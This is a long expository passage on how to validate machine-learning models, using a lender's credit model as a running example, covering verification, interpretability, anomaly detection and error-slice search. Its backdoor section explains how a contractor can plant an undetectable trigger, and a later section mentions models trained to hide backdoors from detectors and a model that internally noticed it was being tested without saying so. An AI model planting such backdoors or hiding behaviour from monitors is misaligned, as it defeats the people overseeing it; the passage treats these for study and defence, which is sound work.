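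*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) applies a stricter standard of understanding, which is also closer to what a lender needs. An explanation of a model should let someone estimate its accuracy from its structure, without running it on sample inputs. Hilton's group trained tiny networks on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They worked hard on one with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers, but did not fully understand it. The collection goes up to 1,408 parameters, and for most of the larger networks Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate accuracy from structure as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. For now, testing remains the better way to learn a model's average accuracy, even for models much smaller than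 the lender's.

### Proofs about every input

Formal verification takes a set of inputs and a property of the output, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. This doesn't require understanding what the units mean.

Suppose the lender wants proof that its tiny network forecasts between 4 and 5 percent for all accounts up to two years old. A verifier can start by bounding each hidden unit. Over this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the forecast lies between 5 − 2 + 0 = 3 and 5 − 0 + 1 = 6. These bounds are correct but too loose, because h₁ is 2 only when h₂ is 1. The verifier therefore splits the range at one year, where the second unit switches on. Up to one year, h₂ is 0 and the forecast is 5 − x, which lies between 4 and 5. From one year on, the forecast is 5 − x + (x − 1) = 4. Together, the two cases prove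 the property for all of the infinitely many ages in the range.

Splitting can take too long because each unit can be on or off, so 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Running the network on a given input easily confirms a violation. But a method that could quickly find violations in every such network would also quickly solve every other problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and logic problems. No such method is known, and none exists unless P = NP.

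This is a worst-case result, proved using networks constructed to encode logic puzzles. A trained network may be much easier to verify because many of its units stay on, or stay off, over the whole input set, so the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for those units.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks used in the annual competition. One consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 units and five inputs. Verifying their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each run. Another benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not mean that the tools solved it. Tools earn no points for cases they cannot settle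 in time.

The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. For the large image classifier, in some properties only a single pixel can vary, while in others all 150,528 colour values can, which is a far larger set of inputs. Difficulty also depends on the network's form. One of the benchmarks uses a program called Relusplitter to rewrite a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify, because fewer of its units stay always on or always off across all the allowed inputs.

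Rounding can also invalidate proofs about software. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so an input very close to the limit can break the property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues checked all counterexamples with the same software to make the results reproducible, but they note that this cannot settle such borderline cases in general. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

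The main difficulty for the lender is deciding what to prove. In one aerospace benchmark, a model estimates how long an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties to be proved require the estimate to move in the right direction when an input changes, and others require it to stay in an expected range for given inputs. Both kinds would also suit a credit model. For example, the lender could try to prove that its forecast never falls when an applicant's debt rises, for all 1.07 billion combinations of answers on its form, which no test could establish. But a verifier cannot check whether the forecast equals the true default rate, because the network does not contain the true rate. A verifier could prove that the model forecasts about 5 percent for every borrower in the bad slice even though that forecast is wrong.

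Proofs about distribution shift have a similar gap. In another benchmark, a second network generates sheared versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier labels all of them correctly. The proof covers only the distortions that the second network can produce.

### Faults that full access does not expose

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor returns a model that does well on the bank's test data but contains a backdoor. With a secret key, the contractor can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain training methods, no efficient procedure can distinguish such a model from one trained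 honestly, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

One of these methods uses random Fourier features. For an application x, it draws many random vectors g, computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) for each, where b is a random offset, and trains only the weights that combine these cosines into a score. The sign of the score determines the decision. A dishonest contractor follows the method except when drawing the vectors. It picks a short secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is close to ½, 1½ or another half-integer. Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the decision reverses too. To anyone who doesn't know s, the vectors look random.

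The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Roughly, the task is to detect a hidden direction along which random vectors are regularly spaced. An efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack requires a quantum computer and exploits the algebraic structure of one family of lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and the group considers some of Anthropic's other results evidence for the security of these unstructured lattices. Continuous learning with errors relies on unstructured lattices, so the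 assumption that it is hard to solve appears to stand. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that even against current encryption standards, which do use structured lattices, the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. This version assumes instead that finding a large, fully connected group hidden in a random graph is computationally hard, so the lattice results do not affect it.

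This theorem is in one way stronger than NP-completeness, because it shows that a contractor can produce hard networks on demand, whereas NP-completeness allows for hard networks being rare. It also implies that, for any training method that allows an undetectable backdoor, no verifier can quickly prove that honestly trained networks resist small changes to their inputs. Such a verifier could not prove this for a backdoored network, because it would be false, so the verifier would tell the two apart and the backdoor would be detectable.

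But the theorem concerns deliberate faults. In an honest training run, nobody chooses the random numbers to hide a secret, and ordinary applicants would almost never trigger the backdoor by accident. The lender's bad slice is much easier to find because it eventually shows up in the outcomes of ordinary loans.

A lender that buys its model from outside has to consider backdoors. It could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the contractor used them. It could also add random noise to each application before scoring it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can neutralise a backdoor if the lender knows a limit on how much the backdoor changes an application, but a contractor who knows about the noise can plan for it. Training the model a little further is less dependable, since some of the other backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues describe survive it.

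### From complete explanations to monitoring tools

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many companies and universities, divides this work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. It identifies unsolved problems in all three.

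Explanations of a model need checking because a wrong one can look convincing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. For example, a lender that uses software to explain its model's loan decisions could run the same software on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanations for both models look equally sensible, they are not evidence about what the trained model learned.

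Two leading groups have since moved away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it would work directly on practical safety problems and measure progress empirically. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Another is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. Anthropic's team also increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved.

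Translating activations into text has been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the activation's information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions helped Anthropic find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

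This training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are also of little use for a credit model trained on tables, because both halves of such a tool start as copies of the model under study, which must therefore be able to generate text.

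### Detecting unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection records a model's internal activity on trusted examples, then flags new outputs that the model seems to produce in a different way. It does not require an explanation of how the model works. Simpler scores computed from a network's final layers can also flag unusual inputs.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models with a known fault. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names in an "Alice" group, and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names in a "Bob" group. They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice names, as examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among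 harder questions with names not used to train the detectors.

Many of the detectors measured how far the activations a for a new question lay from the trusted average μ, using the Mahalanobis distance

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where Σ records how the activations normally vary together. A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction in which the activations usually vary little.

This detector's AUROC averaged 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, but it varied widely between tasks. The following values are averages over the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried.

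| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked well for both models on every task. Llama never properly learned the faulty behaviour on three of the tasks, which explains some of the low scores. It did learn the behaviour on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still did little better than chance there.

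Using several detectors at once did not solve the problem. Detectors based on activations gave nearly the same rankings, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between some pairs. Another type, which estimates how much changes inside the network would affect the answer, was more independent (a correlation of 0.60), but simply combining the two types did not help. Detection was easier in an earlier version of the test with only two names, probably because the detectors could detect the name itself.

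A detector that separated the bad slice from other borrowers with an AUROC of 0.82 would be of limited use to the lender. If its scores were normally distributed, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of the other borrowers would raise 4,900 false alarms a year and catch about 710 of the 2,000 loans in the slice, so only one flagged loan in eight would come from the slice.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations, because an attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal. They change the weights slightly, many times over, and record how the model's loss changes on the trusted examples and on the new input. Suppose a classifier recognises aircraft by their shape. A change that makes it worse at trusted aircraft pictures should also make it less certain about a new picture that it recognises by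 shape. If it calls the new picture an aircraft only because of a planted checkerboard pattern, the two losses will be less closely related. The anomaly score therefore depends on the correlation

Corr[ℓ(trusted example; w), ℓ(new input; w)],

taken over the slightly changed weights w and, in the simplest version, averaged over the trusted examples. A low average is a warning. For the new input, the loss compares the changed model's output with the original model's own prediction, so the method doesn't have to wait for the true outcome.

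Keenan and colleagues also explain why hidden faults should stand out. Changing the weights slightly in some directions hurts performance on trusted examples, while changing them in other directions hardly affects it. A planted fault that used the sensitive directions would reduce ordinary accuracy and attract attention, so a well-hidden fault should lie mostly in the less sensitive ones.

The method outperformed earlier detectors. Across seven kinds of backdoor attack and four image data sets, it averaged 0.93 on a score that rises when attacks are stopped and falls when accuracy on clean inputs is lost, against 0.83 for the next-best method. On language models with backdoors, its AUROC was consistently 0.98 or higher, even for models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. These results are consistent with the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the detector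 sees inputs that trigger the backdoor when they arrive, while the theorem's observer has to judge the model without seeing any.

Most of this evidence comes from backdoors, which create a separate mechanism for the detector to find. Keenan and colleagues also report results on adversarial inputs and out-of-distribution inputs (those drawn from a different distribution than the training data), but they call these results preliminary. The lender's failure may involve no separate mechanism. If its model adds one effect for self-employment and another for account age, it processes the bad slice the same way it processes everyone else. Even a perfect detector of unusual processing would then miss the slice, although the model's forecast for it is wrong.

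### Models designed to be readable

A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing a model that people can read, as Cynthia Rudin recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Explanation software usually fits a simpler model to the opaque one. Rudin argues that nobody would need the original if the simpler model matched it everywhere, and that when it does not, some of its explanations are wrong and the user cannot tell which.

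Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. So many models fit the same data about equally well that there is a good chance one of them is simple. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a contest to explain opaque models of credit risk. Rudin's team tried methods ranging from linear models to deep networks, found that their accuracy differed by less than 1 percent, and entered a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one.

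Reading a model can reveal where it will fail before it is released. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) examined readable models that predict the risk of death from pneumonia. The models had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more intensively, but a hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home. Doctors noticed the error because they knew that asthma is dangerous, and they could easily have missed a similar error about a less familiar trait.

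The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models do lose accuracy on some tasks. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as income or account age. A single pixel or sound sample means little by itself, and the most accurate models for images and speech are large networks. Even on tables, a model may be readable only because it leaves something out. A scorecard that adds up one effect per answer is easy to read, but it cannot single out a combination of answers such as the lender's bad slice. Adding an effect for every pair of the lender's 30 answers would fix that, but somebody would have to check 435 more effects.

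The lender's choice depends on how many defaults would result from using each model. Suppose a readable model would let an analyst notice that the 5 percent forecast for self-employed borrowers with new accounts rests on only 20 past loans. The lender could then avoid the 200 extra defaults a year by reviewing these applications by hand. The readable model would be the better choice if its lower accuracy elsewhere caused fewer than 200 additional defaults a year, about 5 percent of the current total, after allowing for the cost of the reviews.

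## Searching for failure regions before release

A lender that keeps an opaque model has to find the model's failure regions by testing. It sets some past loans aside, searches them for slices with high error, and checks the suspicious slices on loans not used in the search. It then tests the model on inputs that don't appear in its past loans.

### Holding out data by time

The simplest held-out set is a random sample of past loans. It comes from the same years as the training data, so it can reveal borrowers whose risk the model never learned to predict, but it can't show whether the link between traits and risk changed afterwards. To detect such a change, the lender needs an out-of-time test, which uses loans granted later than those in the training set.

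Because of the 12-month label delay, a fair test needs a gap between the training loans and the test loans. Suppose the lender wants to release a model at the start of 2026. The newest loans with known outcomes date from 2024, so these become the test set. A model in use at the start of 2024 could have learned only from loans granted by the end of 2022, so the test leaves out the loans from 2023. Training on a loan granted in December 2023 would give the model information about the test year, because any default would most likely occur during 2024.

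The lender can then search both the random sample and the 2024 loans for slices with high error. If a slice has high error in both, the model probably performed poorly on it from the start, while high error only in 2024 suggests concept drift. No random sample of 2013 loans could have revealed the loss of calibration that Shoeibi and colleagues found in LendingClub loans from 2016.

An out-of-time test covers only changes that happened between the two periods. If 2024 was a calm year, the test gives little evidence of how the model would perform in a recession. The lender will also want to retrain on its newest loans before release, but nobody will have tested the retrained model. The lender can at least compare the old and new models' forecasts slice by slice, which doesn't require loan outcomes.

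### What counts as an error slice

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define an error slice as a set S of examples whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a margin ε:

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | (X, Y) ∈ S] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε.

The slice should also be as coherent as possible, meaning that its members share something a person can recognise. Without this condition the task would be trivial, because one could simply select all borrowers who defaulted. That group has a very high average loss, but nobody can identify its members in advance.

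In a table, coherence comes almost for free, because the search can define each slice by a few column values.

### Searching combinations of columns

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, starts with slices that have one condition, such as "self-employed". For each, it computes the effect size

φ = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(σ²inside + σ²outside),

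where σ² is the variance of the individual losses. Slices above a chosen threshold then go through a significance test, largest first. The program reports those that pass, adds one more condition to each of the others, and repeats until it has found as many slices as the user wants.

For the lender, self-employment alone raises the default rate by only one point and a new account alone by only two, so the search would continue to the pair. But with the signed loss, the pair's effect size is only about 0.35, so the search would miss the pair at the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments. Whether a given borrower defaults is largely chance, so losses vary widely within every group, and even a tripled default rate gives only a modest effect size.

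Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder can hide the worst slices. Once it reports a broad slice, it never looks inside it for a smaller one with a much higher error. Their program instead gives every slice a score,

α × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1),

where n is the number of examples and α sets how much error counts relative to size. It guarantees finding the slices with the highest scores. Adding a condition can only reduce a slice's size and total error, so the program can calculate the best score that any narrower slice could reach and skip whole branches of the search. It took at most 68 seconds on census data with 32,561 people, and under 45 minutes, on a cluster of computers, for 192 million rows of advertising data. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*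 (2025) applies the same search to images by using recorded attributes, such as gender and how much of a person is hidden.

The choice of α can decide whether the lender finds its bad slice. SliceLine requires non-negative errors, such as squared error. If the lender uses squared error and the model forecasts about 4 percent for everyone outside the slice, the error in the slice is about 3.4 times the average. The slice makes up one fiftieth of the loans, so with α = 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, its error must exceed 3.6 times the average for a positive score, and it scores slightly below zero. With α = 0.99, the threshold is only 1.5 times the average. Squared error also raises the scores of slices that are risky but correctly forecast.

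A newer method avoids that drawback by comparing outcomes directly with forecasts. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, call it an unfairness tree. It sorts the borrowers by one variable Z, such as account age, and computes

T = max over z of | share of all defaults with Z ≤ z − share of all predicted defaults with Z ≤ z |.

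If the model is equally accurate for accounts of every age, the two shares rise together and T stays small. The method shuffles the borrowers' paired outcomes and forecasts across the values of Z 500 times to estimate how large T can get by chance. It then splits the data on the variable with the strongest evidence, after correcting for the number of variables, and repeats the procedure within each part.

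In simulations, the method's false alarm rate stayed near its target, and the method was good at finding slices defined by combinations of variables. On six models predicting death after a heart attack, the trees repeatedly split on age, sex, blood pressure and heart failure grade.

A tree examines one variable at a time, though, so it can miss a failure that depends on two variables together. Suppose a validation set of 10,000 loans has 20 more defaults than forecast among self-employed borrowers with new accounts. If the model forecasts a 5 percent default rate for all new accounts and all self-employed borrowers, the excess is about 2.9 standard errors among the 1,000 new accounts and 2.1 among the 2,000 self-employed borrowers. Correcting for 30 tests raises the threshold to about 3.1 standard errors, so the tree could stop before it reached the combination. A search over all pairs would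 avoid this problem. The lender would also need more than 500 shuffles, because 500 cannot measure probabilities below 0.002 and the corrected threshold for 30 tests is 0.0017.

Neher and Wolfson also account for treatment that changes the outcomes being forecast. If people forecast to be at high risk receive treatment, fewer of them have the bad outcome, and a correct model looks too pessimistic. A lender that gives risky applicants smaller loans has the same effect on its own data. The method therefore estimates what would have happened without treatment, using one model of outcomes and another of who receives treatment. The estimate is sound if either model is right.

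### Finding slices in images and text

Photographs have no columns to combine, so many methods start from an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input, with similar inputs getting similar lists.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from a network trained on captioned images, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. It then fits clusters, each with its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions, so a cluster's members tend to look alike and the model tends to make the same kind of error on them. To describe a cluster, it subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class from the cluster's average embedding and finds the phrase closest to the difference. In 1,235 tests where the subset of data the model handled badly was already known, Domino identified it 36 percent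 of the time, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Clustering promotes coherence only indirectly. Yu and colleagues measure it. They link each example to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space and define a slice's manifold compactness as the average number of links from a member to other members. If k is 10 and a typical member has eight of its neighbours inside the slice, the compactness is 8. Their algorithm gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

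Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the neighbours of i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of coherence. A cap on the total weight limits the slice's size. On Domino's own benchmark, 61 percent of the ten most typical members belonged to the true slice when that slice was a rare group, against 53 percent for Domino. This share is called precision at 10.

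*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) names the attributes before it looks for errors. It uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and then to tag every image. It goes through combinations of tags much as SliceLine goes through columns, skipping those with fewer than ten images and discarding any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice containing it. For slices with four attributes, this was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

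On pictures of five kinds of bear, Chen and colleagues found 1,086 slices in which the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, was at least 20 percentage points below its average. Some of these slices are probably noise. If a classifier is 78 percent accurate, about one in 20 slices of ten images will fall that far below the average by chance, even if the classifier has no real weakness on them. But as a group, the slices were useful for choosing new training images. Adding 500 images, taken from the worst slices first, raised accuracy from 78.0 to 83.9 percent, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7 percent.

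Chen and colleagues also compared each model's worst tenth of slices. These overlapped by 86 percent among four object detectors but only 31 percent among three classifiers. A list of one model's worst slices can therefore be a poor guide to another's, even on the same data.

Tags describe an object's properties better than its relations to other objects. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates whole hypotheses, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, and the method keeps the hypotheses for which the tested model's error rises with the score. Its precision at 10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for the best alternative. However, the test had less noise than real use, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every model error outside their predefined slices with the correct answer.

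All these descriptions come from outside the model, so they may name something the model does not use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "medium size" and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It changes one predicted concept at a time on misclassified examples and keeps the concepts that affect the answer most. It clusters the errors by these concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which cluster an example belongs to. The following values are precision at 10 on jointly trained concept bottleneck models.

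| Data set | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Faces | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Sums of two digits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

In some clusters the model predicted every concept correctly and still got the class wrong, usually because the combination was rare in training. The lender's bad slice is similar, since the model has the information that the borrower is self-employed and has a new account. But CB-SLICE works only with this type of model and needs complete concept labels. It also clusters only the errors, so someone still has to measure the error rate among all the cases that fit a cluster's description.

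### Separating real slices from chance

A search that examines many slices will find some that look bad by chance. Chung and colleagues point out that eight tests, each with a 5 percent false positive rate, have a 34 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. At that rate, about 50 of 1,000 sound slices would fail the test.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of slices tried. For 1,000 slices, the probability of getting the result by chance must be at most one in 20,000, which requires an excess of about 3.9 standard errors. Whether the lender's bad slice passes depends on the size of the validation set.

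| | 10,000 loans | 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the slice | 200 | 20 |
| Defaults predicted | 10 | 1 |
| Defaults seen | 30 | 3 |
| Standard error | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Excess in standard errors | 6.5 | 2.1 |

The slice easily passes in the larger set but does not pass in the smaller one, even though its default rate is again three times the forecast. If the forecast were correct, a slice of 20 loans would still have three or more defaults 7.5 percent of the time, so about 75 of 1,000 such slices would look at least as bad.

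Standard errors are only approximate for rare events. If the true risk of default is 5 percent, the exact chance of 30 or more defaults among 200 loans is about one in 11 million. The result remains significant after correcting for the roughly 34,000 combinations of up to three answers on the lender's form, but not after correcting for the 38 million combinations of six. A search that allows longer descriptions therefore needs more loans to confirm the same slice.

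A slice with a true default rate of 15 percent can still fail to pass the correction for 1,000 slices. By the exact calculation, a slice of 200 loans must include at least 25 defaults to pass, which happens about 86 percent of the time at that rate. A slice of 20 loans must include at least seven, which happens about 2 percent of the time.

Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that SliceLine is unlikely to produce false discoveries because it returns only a few slices, usually requires them to be large, and has people inspect the results with the help of statistical tests. By default, a slice must contain at least 32 examples and at least 1 percent of the data. This rule would admit the lender's 200 loans and exclude the 20, but it does not account for how many slices the search examined.

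Testing candidate slices on fresh data is a stronger check. The lender can search half of its 10,000 validation loans with a lenient threshold, then test the ten best candidates on the other half. That second half would contain about 100 loans from the bad slice, with 15 defaults instead of the predicted five. A sound slice would have that many defaults about once in 7,000 times, well below the one in 200 required after correcting for ten candidates. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the error, because the search tends to pick slices that did badly in the first half by chance. If the lender changes the model in response to the results, however, retesting it on the same loans is no longer an independent check.

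Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a two-stage procedure of this kind, called JANUS, on the errors of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In the discovery half of the data, JANUS compares the error rates of examples with and without a property, such as a long question. It then shuffles the property's labels to create decoys, which indicate how large a difference can arise by chance. If 4 of 200 decoys exceed a threshold, about 0.2 of 10 real properties should exceed it by chance. If four real properties do, the estimated share of false findings is 0.2/4, or 5 percent. JANUS accepts an estimated share of up to 10 percent, then requires each property to show a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction in the other half of the data.

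In 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables, the model was wrong on 65 percent of those with a long chain of lookups and 7.5 percent of the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others. The largest difference shrank from 67 percentage points in the half of the data used for discovery to 48 in the other half, as expected when a search picks the most extreme result. On samples from two public benchmarks, SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but neither JANUS nor any of the standard tests confirmed a pattern.

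The decoys had no advantage over standard methods. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 3 to 9 percent of the simulated audits, depending on the data set. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a common correction that is less strict than Bonferroni, did so in about 1.5 percent.

A search that confirms no failure regions may have had too little data. With 115 to 160 examples, JANUS detected a simulated gap of ten points, the same size as the lender's, less than 4 percent of the time. The gap had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to detect it 80 percent of the time.

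### Whether people understand the slices

Once a statistically sound slice of images has been found, somebody has to work out what the images have in common before the developer can collect more like them or stop using the model on them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this step with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of picture on which the model did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual.

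Enough photographs were available to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among these, 73 percent of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49 percent for groups from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35 percent for random samples of errors. Only Domino was clearly better than the random samples.

Coherence was a poor guide to whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60 percent of the time, about the same as for the algorithms' groups overall. These algorithms look for errors, so they can gather the failures from a category of images that the model mostly handles well. All the photographs in a group might show broccoli on pizza even if the model recognises most other broccoli on pizza. The three participants who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

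The remedy is to test each description as a hypothesis on new examples, including ones the model gets right. The lender has less trouble because "self-employed with a new account" already specifies which loans to count. But the lender could still misread the cause, for example by blaming unstable incomes when the problem is that new accounts don't show earlier debts.

### Testing beyond past cases

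Some tests do not need outcomes, because the tester knows how the forecast should respond to a change in the input. If two co-borrowers swap places on the form, the forecast should stay the same. If an applicant's debt rises and nothing else changes, the forecast should not fall. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar when they shifted the recorded time of day in the kidney model's data.

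Changing each of the 30 answers, one at a time, on 100,000 past applications takes only three million forecasts and covers many combinations of answers that no borrower has given. But these tests, like formal verification, miss forecasts that are consistently wrong, such as 5 percent for everyone in the bad slice.

Simulated scenarios change many inputs together. The lender could take last year's applications, cut incomes by 10 percent, add recent job losses, and see how the forecasts change. To measure errors, it also has to simulate who defaults. A driving simulator records every pedestrian's position, so the model's detections can be checked against it, but the default rates in a simulated recession are only assumptions. The lender can still use the simulation to work out the consequences of an assumption. If a recession spread the slice's ten-point error to all 20,000 self-employed borrowers,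 the unexpected defaults would rise from 200 to 2,000 a year.

An optimiser can search for failures instead of waiting for a scenario to contain one. It looks for

max over x in A of ℓ(f(x), y\*(x)),

where A is the set of allowed inputs and y\*(x) is the correct answer according to a simulator or rule. A simple version tries random inputs, keeps those with the largest errors, alters them slightly and repeats. This can be far more effective than random testing, as the sphere experiment of Gilmer and colleagues showed. The choice of A matters, because an unrestricted search will soon produce an applicant who is both employed and retired. How often a valid failure will occur in use is a separate question.

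The lender has no y\*(x) for a new kind of applicant, so it can search for valid applications on which two equally accurate models disagree most and ask a credit expert to review them. It can also start from known failures. Chen and colleagues took slices on which a model was known to perform badly, replaced one tag in each with the most similar alternative, and tested the model on images matching the new tags. Performance on these images was below average by 7.6 percent for image classification, 34.5 percent for body pose estimation and 64.6 percent for object detection. If its model fails on self-employed borrowers with new accounts, the lender could similarly look next at temporary workers with new accounts.

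The most serious objection to all these searches is that they can find only failures that their data, attributes or simulator can represent. The lender's validation set excludes applicants it rejected, so a search of that set cannot show how the model would treat them under a looser lending policy. A search over the application form cannot isolate couriers whose pay has just fallen, because the form records last year's income.

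Adding attributes helps with part of this problem. Neher and Wolfson note that the search can use variables that are not inputs to the model, so the lender could add the borrower's industry or the advertising channel. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use language models to label data by any criterion a user can put into words, which would let the lender search the free-text answers on its forms. But somebody still has to think of the criterion, and labelling can't provide outcomes for people who never received a loan. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend using them alongside standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

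## Estimating how often rare failures will occur

A search for failures concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause them, so the number it finds doesn't measure how many will occur in ordinary use. That number is easiest to estimate when a single test can reveal a failure. For example, a lender can immediately check any application to see whether the model's forecast of default risk wrongly falls when the applicant's debt rises. A single default, however, isn't enough to show that a forecast was wrong.

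### What a clean test proves

Suppose the lender runs this check on n applications, drawn independently at random, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance would be only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

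p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the lender can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3 percent. The model could still fail up to 3,000 times in a million uses, which is ten years of loans.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests are clean | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
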